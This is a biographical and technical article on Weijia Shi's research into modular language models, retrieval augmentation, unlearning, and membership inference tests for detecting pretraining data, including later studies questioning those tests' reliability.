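# Weijia Shi: career and research on retrieval, training data and unlearning in language models

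## Education, career and the argument of the dissertation

Weijia Shi is a computer scientist who works on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She completed a PhD at the University of Washington in 2026 under Luke Zettlemoyer and Noah A. Smith. Much of her research concerns the text that developers feed into these models: how to tell whether a developer trained a model on a particular text, how to undo that text's effects, and how to give a model access to documents without training on them. In her dissertation, *Breaking the Language Model Monolith*, Shi (2026) argues that developers should build a model from separable parts instead of fitting a single set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to all the data at once.

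Developers collect training text mainly by crawling the web, and at the scale they need, it inevitably includes personal information and copyrighted work. They rarely disclose what they used. A novelist therefore has no practical way to find out whether a company trained a model on her books, measure what difference they made, or have them removed. Shi and her coauthors have worked on several parts of this problem. Min-K% Prob tests whether a text was in a model's training data, the MUSE benchmark measures how well methods for removing such data work, and FlexOlmo is a model whose operator can switch off individual data sources.

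### How a language model absorbs text

A language model predicts text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the text before it. Researchers write this token probability as p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). Shi illustrated it in a guest lecture, *Beyond Monolithic Language Models*, with the unfinished sentence "Steve Jobs was the CEO of" and the candidates Microsoft, Apple and Google. A good model gives Apple a high probability and the other two low ones.

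It gets there through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers run the model on the pretraining data, often trillions of tokens, and repeatedly adjust its parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The fact about Apple ends up in the parameters because many texts contain it, and a phone number or a page of a novel can end up there in the same way. Each text's effect is spread across billions of parameters, so it is hard to trace or undo.

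Shi uses "memorization" to mean that a model encodes specific sequences from its training data and reproduces them verbatim when prompted. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated in 2021 that targeted prompts can extract such passages from large models. However, a model can be trained on a text without being able to recite it. It may only assign the text's sentences somewhat higher probabilities than it would have without that training. Membership tests are designed to detect this difference, which tends to be greater in larger models and for texts that appear more often in the training data.

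### Education and career

Shi studied at UCLA before moving to Seattle. She lists her degree as a BS in computer science and applied math on a later homepage, but as a BS in computer science with a minor in math on an earlier one. The earlier page's career list places her at UCLA from April 2018 to June 2020 and at the University of Pennsylvania from May to September 2019. In her dissertation's acknowledgements, Shi thanks Kai-Wei Chang, Dan Roth and Adnan Darwiche, her mentors from those years, for teaching her how to do research when she had no experience. One of her main undergraduate projects built on ELMo, a 2018 method that represents a word with different numbers depending on the sentence around it. Zettlemoyer was one of ELMo's authors, and Shi recalls accepting his PhD offer very quickly.

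She started at the University of Washington in September 2020 and, by her own account, spent the first two years unsure what to work on. She credits Zettlemoyer with being patient during that time, and with giving her unusual freedom while steering her toward problems that mattered. Smith, with whom she later worked closely, could quickly pick out the core of an idea and turn it into a sharp research question. She writes that early on she often went into meetings with her advisors feeling she had to prove she had worked hard enough that week, and that she only gradually understood that neither of them cared about that.

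In June 2022, near the end of her second year, Shi began working part-time at Meta, an experience she calls "life-changing." She says four researchers there, Mike Lewis, Scott Yih, Chunting Zhou and Lili Yu, in many ways became her "third advisors." Lewis and Yih coauthored REPLUG, her best-known paper on retrieval, and FlexOlmo. According to her later homepage, she spent two and a half years at Meta, but the dated list ends the job in September 2024, after about two and a quarter years. Zettlemoyer has positions at both the university and the company; his University of Washington page lists him as a professor there and a senior research director at Meta. After Meta, Shi became a visiting researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, and she announced the release of FlexOlmo on her homepage during that period.

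Her dissertation belongs to a line of work in Zettlemoyer's group. Two of his students who graduated in 2024 wrote theses on related subjects, Suchin Gururangan on decentralizing language models and Sewon Min on rethinking how they use data. Min and Gururangan share first authorship of SILO, a 2024 paper, coauthored by Shi, that proposed keeping legally risky text in a separate datastore. Min is also listed last on FlexOlmo, a position that usually indicates a senior role in computer science papers. Shi's most frequent collaborator on copyright and unlearning has been Yangsibo Huang. The two share first authorship, with others, of MUSE, an evaluation of methods for copyright takedown, and a study of how image and video generators reproduce copyrighted characters.

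Shi was a Machine Learning Rising Star in 2023 and a Data Science Rising Star in 2024. Her paper *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* received an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main conference on language processing. Another of her papers, *s1*, received the best paper award at a workshop on reasoning and planning at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. From November 2023, she held office hours for an hour or two a week to advise undergraduates and master's students on research or applying to graduate school.

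Shi's doctorate is the latest step in her career that dated records establish. The university's library holds *Breaking the language model monolith* (2026) as a PhD thesis, so the degree is complete. Announcements for her talks at the University of Chicago on February 9, 2026, and the University of Toronto on March 10 still described her as a PhD candidate. Her current post is less clear. In the thesis acknowledgements she says she no longer works at Meta, though she still drops in at the office. Zettlemoyer's page lists the first jobs of most of his former students, but as of September 2026 it did not include Shi among them.

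### The case against the monolith

Shi calls a language model monolithic when it stores all its knowledge in one jointly trained set of parameters and serves every use. She grants that this design has produced very capable systems. Her objections concern what happens after training, when someone wants to correct the model, protect a person or withdraw a text.

A monolithic model goes out of date because its knowledge is fixed when it is trained. If a company changes its chief executive, the model keeps naming the old one until its developer retrains it. Errors are also hard to fix because knowledge is spread over billions of parameters, with no single entry to correct. On her later homepage, Shi describes targeted updates, whether to add knowledge, improve behavior or remove data, as nearly impossible without very expensive retraining.

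Unlike a stale fact, which harms the user who relies on it, a memorized medical record harms a person who may never have used the model. Retraining from scratch without the record would solve the problem, but it is too expensive to do for every request. The alternative is machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Shi and her coauthors tested eight unlearning methods with MUSE and found none that met all their requirements. She takes this as a reason to design models with control over data from the start, so that nobody has to remove it after training.

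The last objection is that owners lack control over how their texts are used. It is difficult to trace which training texts influenced an answer, so an owner cannot audit the use of her text even if she knows that a developer used it. She might reasonably want a say over the text even if the model could never recite it, because it contributed to a commercial product.

Shi's remedy is modularity, which means building a system from separate components that people can develop, inspect, update and combine. She divides it into two kinds. Model modularity leaves the language model as it is and adds outside tools, such as a retriever that finds relevant documents or a specialist program that analyzes images. REPLUG works this way. Data modularity changes the language model itself, building it from parts that different people train on different datasets. FlexOlmo is her main example. In her 2026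 talks, Shi called these external and internal modularity.

Retrieval and data modularity address different parts of the problem. If a fact sits in an outside document collection, an operator can update it without retraining, point a user to its source, or delete it. Chatbots that search the web before answering already work this way. But retrieval does not remove text that the model absorbed in pretraining, which stays in the parameters and can still appear in its output. Data modularity can remove some of what the parameters hold, because removing a part of the model removes what that part learned from its own dataset. In FlexOlmo, though, data owners train their parts around a shared public model. Switching off a part does not affect what the shared model learned, so a writer whose novel was used to train it would be little better off.

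Shi arrived at this framing over several years. In *Beyond Monolithic Language Models*, a talk at Stanford, Shi (2024) argued that making models larger would not by itself fix false statements, outdated knowledge, or copyright and privacy risks, and proposed models that consult outside data and tools as one response. Her earlier homepage, which lists talks up to December 2024, described pretraining and retrieval as her main interests and said she also studied copyright and privacy. The later homepage and the dissertation present all of these as consequences of one design choice. This may make the work look more unified than it was while she was doing it, and some of her best-known papers fit the framing better than others.

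Shi and Hongjin Su were joint first authors on Instructor (2023), a model that turns texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare them. Users describe their task in words, and the model tailors the numbers to it. Instructor is well suited to use in a retriever and, according to the later homepage, has passed 10 million downloads. Visual Sketchpad (2024), on which Shi and Yushi Hu were joint first authors, lets a model that handles images draw lines and sketches as it works through a problem, and use specialist vision programs such as object detectors. It raised the accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on complex visual reasoning tasks. For LMFusion (2025), also known as LlamaFusion, Shi and Xiaochuang Han, also joint first authors, added image-processing modules to Llama 3, Meta's text model, without changing its original parameters. The *s1* paper (2025), on which Shi was one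 of four joint first authors, is about test-time scaling, which means getting better answers by letting a model compute for longer before it responds. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) used several models together to identify gaps in a model's knowledge, so that it could decline to answer instead of making something up. Shi was the second of its six authors, after Shangbin Feng. Neither *s1* nor the abstention paper has its own section in the dissertation.

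In LMFusion, splitting a model into separate modules improved its performance. This matters to the whole program because joint training lets everything a model learns inform everything else, and a design that gives this up could lose ability in exchange for control. When Shi and her coauthors trained all of Llama 3 on images and text together, with equal learning rates for both, its performance on text fell by 7 percent and did not recover. Slowing the learning on text reduced the damage but weakened the model's handling of images, and no setting avoided both losses. With separate modules for images and the text parameters frozen, the model kept its language ability. It also matched or beat Transfusion, a jointly trained model from Zhou and Yu's project at Meta, on every task tested, with half the computation on images.

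The result is encouraging for modularity, but text and images are unusually easy to separate because the type of each input is always known. The datasets of two hospitals or two publishers have no such clear boundary. Shi's case also rests partly on the failure of unlearning, which she describes as an open problem, not an impossibility. An efficient and reliable way to remove data from an ordinary model would eliminate one of her main reasons for building a different kind, though the owner of a text would still be unable to see how a model had used it.

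## Retrieval: supplying a model with documents it was not trained on

In retrieval augmentation, a retriever searches a collection for documents relevant to a question, and the model receives them along with the question. Three of Shi's 2023 papers address difficulties with this method: connecting a retriever to a model that only its developer can modify, getting the model to use the documents, and preparing it during training to do so.

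### REPLUG: adding retrieval through an API

When Shi developed REPLUG in 2022, most retrieval systems required changes to the language model. RETRO, for example, added layers for processing retrieved text, and the model had to be trained with them. Outsiders could not do this with GPT-3 or Codex, because OpenAI offered both models only through an API, a service that takes in text and returns the model's output. *REPLUG* (Shi, Min et al., 2023) showed that retrieval could improve such models with only black-box access, meaning access to their inputs and outputs, including token probabilities.

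REPLUG's retriever turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, then picks the documents whose numbers are most similar to the question's. The obvious next step is to paste them all into the prompt, but a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. REPLUG instead puts each document before the question separately, runs the model once per document, and averages the predictions:

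p(y | c) = Σ_d w(d, c) × p(y | d, c)

Here c is the question, y is a possible next token, and the sum runs over the retrieved documents d. The weight w(d, c) is e^s(d, c) divided by the sum of e^s over all the retrieved documents, where s is the similarity between document and question. The weights therefore add up to 1, and more relevant documents count for more. The differences are mild. For example, if the only two retrieved documents had similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, their weights would be 0.55 and 0.45.

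A document can resemble a question without helping to answer it, so Shi and her coauthors also trained the retriever using the model's predictions. They split each of 800,000 passages in half, and the retriever used the first half to find 20 documents. The researchers then placed each document in turn before the first half and recorded the probability that Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, gave to the real second half. The documents that raised this probability most counted as the most helpful. Training left Curie unchanged and adjusted the retriever so that its similarity scores ranked documents more as Curie's probabilities did.

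Shi and colleagues tested REPLUG on the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and academic papers. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 0.80 alone, 0.77 with the original retriever and 0.75 with the trained one. Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, the average improvement was 4.7 percent with the original retriever and 7.7 percent with the trained one. Averaging over random documents made predictions worse, so the benefit did not come from averaging alone. In one example the researchers examined, retrieval helped most with a rare name, the Chinese poet Li Bai's.

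Training the retriever on Curie's predictions helped all eight models, which suggests that different models benefit from similar documents. But the training passages also came from the Pile, so the retriever may partly have learned what is useful in that collection. The training helped less on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, for which the retriever searched Wikipedia. Codex answered 40.6 percent of the questions correctly without retrieval, 44.7 percent with the retriever before this training and 45.5 percent after it.

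Other researchers had earlier pasted ten retrieved documents into a single Codex prompt and reached 44.2 percent. Most of the improvement on these questions therefore came from having the documents, and little from REPLUG's way of combining them. Models can now take in far more text at once, which further weakens the case for running them once per document.

### Context-aware decoding: when the model overlooks the document

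A model can receive the right document and still give the answer it learned in training. In her dissertation, Shi gives the example of LLaMA, a Meta model whose training data predates the 2022 World Cup. The model may answer "Two" when asked how many World Cups Argentina has won, even if its prompt includes a document stating that Argentina won in 1978, 1986 and 2022.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a remedy that requires no training. Context-aware decoding runs the model twice, with and without the document, and favors the tokens that the document made more likely. Each possible next token y gets the score

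p(y | c, d)^(1+a) × p(y | c)^(−a)

and the method rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The number a sets the strength of the correction. At a = 0 the model behaves as usual, and if the document makes no difference to the probabilities, neither does the correction.

Suppose, hypothetically, that with the document the model gives "Two" a probability of 0.5 and "Three" 0.4, and without it 0.8 and 0.1. Ordinary decoding would favor "Two." At a = 1, "Two" scores 0.5² / 0.8, or about 0.31, and "Three" scores 0.4² / 0.1, or 1.6. Normalizing over these two answers gives "Three" a probability of about 0.84.

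The same calculation can also favor a bad answer. Suppose the document raises the probability of the token "1978" from 0.0002 to 0.02. The token is still unlikely, but its score is 2.0, which is higher than the score for "Three." Because dividing by a very small probability can give an unlikely token the highest score, a has to be chosen with care. The researchers used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for tests in which the document contradicts what the model has learned.

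One of those tests was NQ-Swap, which takes questions from Natural Questions and replaces the correct answer in the supporting document with a random name of a person, place or other entity. The model scores a point for giving the replacement. The method raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6 to 37.7 percent. The new score is about 3.9 times the old one, but the paper calls this a 2.9-fold improvement because it counts only the gain. The model still failed to give the document's answer on more than 60 percent of the questions. In another test, the prompt asked for a quote ending in "early" and supplied the opening "Better late than." The method raised LLaMA-30B's score on such tasks from 25.8 to 50.6 percent by making it less likely to complete the familiar proverb.

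A model scores well on NQ-Swap by repeating a false statement from a document. This is a reasonable way to measure whether the model follows the document, but following a document is sometimes a mistake. If the document is outdated, concerns someone else with the same name, or was written to mislead, context-aware decoding makes the model more likely to repeat the error, even when its parameters hold the right answer. The method cannot check which source is correct, so it is better suited to a company answering questions from its own current manuals than to a chatbot that searches the open web.

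The method also helped much less with models that already followed documents well. The larger version of FLAN-T5, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, rose only from 73.0 to 77.1 percent on NQ-Swap. On the original questions, with accurate documents, its score fell from 85.5 to 82.5. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to FLAN-T5's training, which included that dataset. Today's chatbots are also trained to follow instructions, so the method would probably affect them more as it did FLAN-T5 than as it did LLaMA.

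### In-context pretraining: learning from related documents

Part of the problem may be how developers arrange the pretraining data. A model trains on long stretches of text, but most documents are short, so developers usually join random documents to fill each stretch. A recipe might follow a court ruling. The earlier document then doesn't help the model predict the later one, so the model gets little practice at using one text to understand another, which it needs to do with retrieved documents.

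Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Pretraining*, changed the order of the training documents but kept the data and the training method. They used a retriever to find each document's ten nearest neighbors and removed near-duplicates, which the model could have simply copied. They then built a path through the collection, moving each time to the most similar unused document. When a document had no unused neighbors, the path jumped to an unused document with the fewest links. Finally, they cut the path into stretches of 8,192 tokens.

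The path matters because it uses each document only once. A simpler method is to group each document with its nearest neighbors, but some documents are neighbors of many others, so the model sees them repeatedly and gets less variety. In the experiments, this simpler method did worse than random order. In Shi's dissertation, the step-by-step summary describes something closer to the simpler method, although the discussion of the results refers to the path.

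The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on 306 billion tokens and tested them on seven classification datasets, with 32 worked examples in the prompt. The tasks included identifying a text's topic and judging whether a review is positive. Average accuracy was 66.0 percent with random order and 71.3 percent with related documents. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the score rose from 10.5 to 21.9.

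The results on factual questions bear most directly on retrieval:

| Test | Random order, no retrieval | Random order, with retrieval | Related documents, no retrieval | Related documents, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 17.0 | 28.5 | 17.0 | 32.2 |
| TriviaQA | 49.3 | 48.1 | 48.0 | 51.6 |

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, retrieval slightly hurt the model trained on documents in random order but helped the one trained with related documents grouped together. Without retrieval, the second model did no better than the first, so its gain came from using the retrieved documents better, not from knowing more facts.

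Sorting the documents took less than a day, while training the largest model took nine days on 128 processors. The researchers tested the method only by training models from scratch, although they say that developers could also use the sorted data for fine-tuning. The improvement was only about 5 percent on a set of long-document tasks for which they fine-tuned the models, and they suggest that fine-tuning may have reduced it.

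### SILO: keeping risky text out of the parameters

These methods don't change which texts a developer trains on, so they can't remove what a model learned in pretraining. In *SILO Language Models* (2023), Min, Gururangan, Shi and colleagues proposed dividing the data by legal risk. They trained the model's parameters only on text in the public domain or under permissive licenses, and put copyrighted or private text in a searchable store that the model consults when it is used. An owner who objects can have a text deleted from the store, and it then no longer contributes to any prediction.

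The store has an entry for every token of its text, recording which token it is and a numerical representation of the passage before it. To predict the next token, SILO finds the stored passages most similar to the current text and counts which tokens followed them, giving closer matches more weight. It then mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

p(y) = λ × p_model(y) + (1 − λ) × p_store(y)

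The researchers chose λ, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each kind of text. Because the system looks up specific passages, people can also see which ones influenced a prediction. When it predicted the word "Azkaban" in the sixth Harry Potter book, for example, the closest match was a passage from the fourth.

The main drawback is that SILO is worse at predicting the kinds of text that its permissive training data lacks. The researchers compared its perplexity with that of Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on legally risky text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

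| Text | SILO without the store | SILO with the store | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of eight kinds of text | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, the store closed about 90 percent of the gap, but it closed only 28 percent for books, where copyright is a central concern. The tests also favored SILO, because each used a store filled with the same kind of text as the test. Pythia had no store, and Min and colleagues found that adding one improved it too. Keeping risky text out of the parameters therefore still lowers performance when both models can use retrieval.

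SILO was also much slower with a store. The model processed about 1,829 tokens per second alone, but only 71 with a store of about a billion tokens at the fastest search setting tested. The researchers caution that their machine's unusually slow storage exaggerated the difference. They also tried putting retrieved passages in the prompt, which was faster but reduced average perplexity only to 16.9. Averaging predictions over ten passages, as in REPLUG, gave better results than using one, but they decided the improvement did not justify running about 20 times slower than the model alone.

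To test deletion, the researchers measured how well SILO predicted each Harry Potter book with and without the other six in the store. Average perplexity was 12.9 with the other books and 16.5 without them, close to the 17.4 of the model with no store. Deletion removed most of the benefit the model had gained from the series. An operator may still need the copyright holder's permission to put a book in the store, and SILO can copy from the book while it is there. The researchers also did not filter personal information out of the permissively licensed training data, so some private details could still end up in the model's parameters.

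### Retrieval since these experiments

Shi's 2026 dissertation presents retrieval as one part of a larger system, where it shares computing time with other tools and planning steps. She considers it an open question how to divide that time, for example whether a system should retrieve more documents or spend longer processing those it has. Long passages take more computation and can distract the model with irrelevant material. RECOMP, another method she worked on, condenses passages to what is relevant to the question and skips retrieval when it would not help.

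Researchers are still working on how much weight a model should give to a document. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) aims to prevent the kind of method Shi proposed from making answers worse. It is also hard to tell whether an answer came from the retrieved text or from the model's parameters, as Shi and colleagues acknowledged about REPLUG. A link to a document beside an answer therefore does not prove that the model used the document.

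## Detecting whether a text was in the training data

A retrieval system can log which documents it gave to the model. Outsiders have no such record for pretraining, so they have to look for traces of the training data in the model's output. Researchers call this membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) posed the basic problem of deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data, with only black-box access to the model. One of the paper's datasets held hospital discharge records, where a person's presence alone reveals something private.

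In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), Shi, Anirudh Ajith and colleagues asked whether a given text had been used to pretrain a language model. Shi and Ajith contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at ICLR 2024.

A high probability alone does not prove that a model was trained on a text, because models also give high probabilities to predictable text, such as a standard legal notice. Earlier tests corrected for this with a reference model trained on similar data without the text. If the model under test gave the text a much higher probability than the reference model did, it had probably been trained on that text. This approach did not work for pretraining data, because outsiders rarely know what data they would have to imitate, and training a second large model costs too much. Pretraining also leaves a weaker signal, because developers usually train on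 each text about once, whereas fine-tuning often repeats the same examples several times.

### Min-K% Prob

Min-K% Prob needs no reference model. Shi and Ajith's group reasoned that an unseen text probably contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, and that a text from the training data probably contains fewer of them. The test has three steps. It takes the logarithm of each token's probability given the preceding text, keeps the k percent of tokens with the lowest values, and averages those:

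Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum is over the tokens kept, and E is the number of those tokens. A higher score (closer to zero) suggests that the text was in the training data. The researchers tried values of k from 10 to 50 and chose 20.

Suppose, for example, that two texts have ten tokens each. At k = 20, only the two least probable tokens count.

| | First eight tokens | Last two tokens | Average of all ten | Min-K% score |
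|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen text | −1 each | −2 and −3 | −1.3 | −2.5 |
| Unseen text | −1 each | −6 and −9 | −2.3 | −7.5 |

With natural logarithms, −1 means a probability of about 0.37 and −9 means about 1 in 8,100. The eight easy tokens don't help show whether a text was in the training data, and including them in the average shrinks the difference produced by the other two. Dropping them widens the gap between the texts from 1 to 5. A wider gap helps only if the scores don't also vary much more from one text to the next, so the researchers had to check the idea on real texts. To decide whether a text was in the training data, the user also has to choose a threshold, which requires texts whose status is already known.

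### The WikiMIA benchmark

Shi and Ajith's group built WikiMIA to supply such texts. They used dates to label Wikipedia articles about events as seen or unseen. The unseen set has 394 articles from 2023 onward, which models released earlier could not have been trained on. The seen set has 394 articles from before 2017, which were probably in the training data of any later model that used Wikipedia.

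The researchers tested five models, with 2.8 billion to 66 billion parameters, on the original articles and on ChatGPT's paraphrases of them. They measured AUC, the chance that a test scores a random seen text above a random unseen one. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72, while the best earlier method, which uses the average over all tokens, reached 0.67. Detection was easier with larger models and longer texts.

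An AUC of 0.72 means that, given one seen and one unseen article chosen at random, the test ranks them in the wrong order 28% of the time, compared with 33% for the earlier method and 50% for guessing. Judging a single article is harder because there is no second article to compare it with. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, even the best threshold would misjudge about a third of the articles.

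### Books, planted questions and Harry Potter

The researchers then applied the test to three practical problems. The first was whether OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on copyrighted books. To set a threshold, they took 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized and 50 first published in 2023, with 100 excerpts of 512 words from each. Min-K% Prob separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.88, against 0.84 for the plain average. They next applied the threshold to 100 copyrighted books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated by torrent. In nearly 90 percent of these books, the test classified more than half of the excerpts as training data, and in seven, including *The Violin of Auschwitz*, it classified all of them as training data. The researchers called this strong evidence that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on books from Books3.

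The second problem was contamination, where test questions end up in the training data and inflate a model's score. The researchers inserted 200 examples from each of four datasets into ordinary web text, held out another 200 from each, and trained LLaMA further on the resulting 27 million tokens. Min-K% Prob distinguished the inserted examples from the held-out ones with an average AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.84 for the plain average. Its AUC ranged from 0.98 for film reviews to 0.74 for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Detection improved when an example appeared more often, but got worse when the researchers used a tenth of the original learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the parameters. The AUC for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, then fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

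The third application was an audit of a version of Llama 2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had altered to make it forget Harry Potter. Shi and colleagues split the first four books into about 1,000 passages and scored each one with the original model and the altered one. Where the two scores differed by less than about 15 percent, they suspected the unlearning had failed. This method flagged 188 passages, while the plain average flagged none. They prompted the altered model with the first 200 words of each flagged passage and sampled 20 continuations per passage. For 10 of the 188, GPT-4 rated at least one continuation 4 or higher out of 5 for similarity to the real story.

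They also filtered 1,000 questions about the series in the same way. The altered model could still name Hagrid's giant spider, Aragog, and correctly answered that a dragon guards the vaults at Gringotts, though it placed the bank in "the Harry Roper series by T.L. Knighton." On the 103 flagged questions, its answers contained on average 23 percent of the words in GPT-4's reference answers, compared with 10 percent on the rest.

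### The problem with dates

WikiMIA's unseen articles are at least six years newer than its seen ones, and they mention people, events and products that did not exist when the seen ones were written. A model would assign those names a low probability in any case. A high AUC could therefore mean that the test detects an article's date rather than its presence in the training data.

Shi helped to show how serious this is. With Zettlemoyer and others, she coauthored a study by Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, which used the Pythia models. These models suit the purpose because their training collection, the Pile, comes with a test set from the same sources and period that the developers held out of training. On the Pile as a whole, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.521 with the largest Pythia model, barely better than guessing. The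 researchers then kept the seen Wikipedia articles, which dated from before March 2020, and replaced the unseen ones with articles from August 2023 onward:

| Test on the largest Pythia model | Unseen articles from the same period | Unseen articles from August 2023 onward |
|---|---|---|
| Min-K% Prob | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Plain average | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |

Changing only the dates raised Min-K% Prob from near chance to almost exactly its average on WikiMIA. Duan and colleagues did not conclude that dates fully explained the earlier results, because they could not reproduce the original setup. They gave two reasons for the weak performance on matched articles. Models are trained on a huge amount of text about once, so each document leaves little trace. Documents outside the training data also share many phrases with those in it. On average, more than 30 percent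 of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared somewhere in the training data. One exception was code from GitHub, where Min-K% Prob reached 0.683.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) made the same point in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, using "blind" tests that don't use the model. One test finds the latest date in an article and labels the article seen if that date is before 2023. On WikiMIA, it identified 52.3 percent of the seen articles while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the unseen ones. A classifier based only on which words an article contained identified 94.7 percent. The best published result from a test that did use a model was 43.2 percent.

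The GPT-3 book study has the same flaw as WikiMIA, because every unseen book in its validation set dates from 2023. Das and colleagues' word classifier reached an AUC of 0.914 on these excerpts without using GPT-3, compared with 0.88 for Min-K% Prob. When they let no author appear in both the classifier's training and test data, its AUC fell to 0.803. Min-K% Prob may therefore have picked up some real evidence of training, but this experiment can't show how much.

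The threshold is a bigger problem because the researchers chose it to separate older, memorized books from new ones, and the Books3 titles they then tested were also older. Many of those titles might have scored above the threshold even if OpenAI had never used them. A proper check would need older books that OpenAI had definitely left out, and outsiders had no way to identify any. The figure of nearly 90 percent is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on those particular books.

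The other two applications are more convincing. In the contamination experiment, the researchers knew which examples they had planted, and the unseen examples came from the same datasets. However, the experiment was small, and Min-K% Prob only narrowly outperformed the plain average. The Harry Potter audit compared two models on the same passage, so the passage's date could not explain the result, and the researchers confirmed their suspicions by looking at what the altered model wrote. But a model can learn that Hedwig is an owl from reviews and fan sites, so the audit shows only that the altered model still knew about the series, not that it had kept the text of the books. Shi later worked on MUSE, a more systematic evaluation of unlearning.

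### Stronger tests and better controls

Min-K% Prob might have done poorly on matched texts because it lacks a reference model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by doing the compute-heavy training that others had avoided. They trained more than 4,000 models of up to about 1 billion parameters. Each test used 128 reference models trained on different random halves of a dataset, so a given text was in the training data of some models but not others. They then checked which group the target model's behavior on that text resembled more.

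The test did better than guessing, but its AUC was only 0.547 to 0.699 when the researchers trained models on a realistic amount of text, once through. Ten passes over the data raised it to 0.797 for one model. For many individual texts, the chance of a correct answer was close to one half and could change with the order of the training data. A correct answer also did not mean that the model would reproduce the text. Of the 1,000 texts that the test ranked as most likely to have been in the training data, 713 were, but even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

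Two studies from October 2026 used OLMo 2, a family of models from Ai2 whose training data is public. *OLMo-Detect* (Tao Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on seen and unseen texts matched on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. (Tao Shi, at the University of Melbourne, is a different researcher from Weijia Shi.) The best AUC was 0.68, reached by two methods. One of them, among the oldest and simplest, compares a text's probability with how far a file-compression program can shrink it. Min-K% Prob reached 0.66 overall but only 0.57 on pretraining data. Much of the success came from purpose-built sets of math problems, on which the more effective methods averaged 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else. Without the matching, some AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, and not all of them rose.

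Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the most tightly controlled test in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They paired documents of the same kind with similar length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to train on. They then repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's training with the chosen documents inserted. For comparison, they used the model from Ai2's own run of that stage, which was nearly identical but had not been trained on those documents.

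Training left a trace. In 85.4 percent of pairs, the new model's probabilities rose more, compared with the twin's, for the inserted document than for its partner. Min-K% Prob, which has no twin to compare with, did barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.527. Even with the twin as a reference, a test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unseen documents detected only 3.8 percent of the inserted ones. Separate thresholds for each kind of text and a more refined score raised this to 31.4 percent, but to only 12.5 percent for scientific papers.

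Repetition helped much more. When the training data contained eight copies of a paper, the test caught 79 percent at the same error rate, although that figure comes from only about 100 pairs. After the model was trained further to become a chatbot, 89 percent of the average effect remained.

### What a rights-holder can establish

A novelist with one book and access to a model's token probabilities might be able to use Min-K% Prob to find passages to examine further, as in the Harry Potter audit, but the score is too unreliable to support an accusation. A positive result is also less reliable when the developer used few of the texts being tested. Banaei and colleagues calculated that if only 0.2 percent of the documents tested had been in the training data, more than 99 percent of those flagged by their twin-based test would be false positives.

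Training is easier to detect for a publisher with many works, because small traces add up. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that such tests work on language models only when they combine many documents. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting training on the collection, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. When the reference was an earlier public version of the model instead of the twin, the same result required 87 pairs.

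Both figures depend on having comparable documents that the developer did not use. Banaei and colleagues tested 13 scientific papers that they had not inserted into the training data, using posts from a question-and-answer site for comparison. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 percent of the time, because training on other scientific papers had raised the probabilities of these ones too. A close reference model is also hard to obtain. Outsiders can build one most easily for a model like OLMo 2, but its training data is published, so they could search it instead of running the test.

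Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that no ordinary membership test can convince a judge that a commercial model was trained on a particular text. The accuser would have to show how rarely the test flags a text the developer did not use, which requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without that text. Comparing the published text with unpublished drafts does not solve this. A model that had never seen the Harry Potter books would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability than a name J.K. Rowling had rejected, because the published name appears all over the web.

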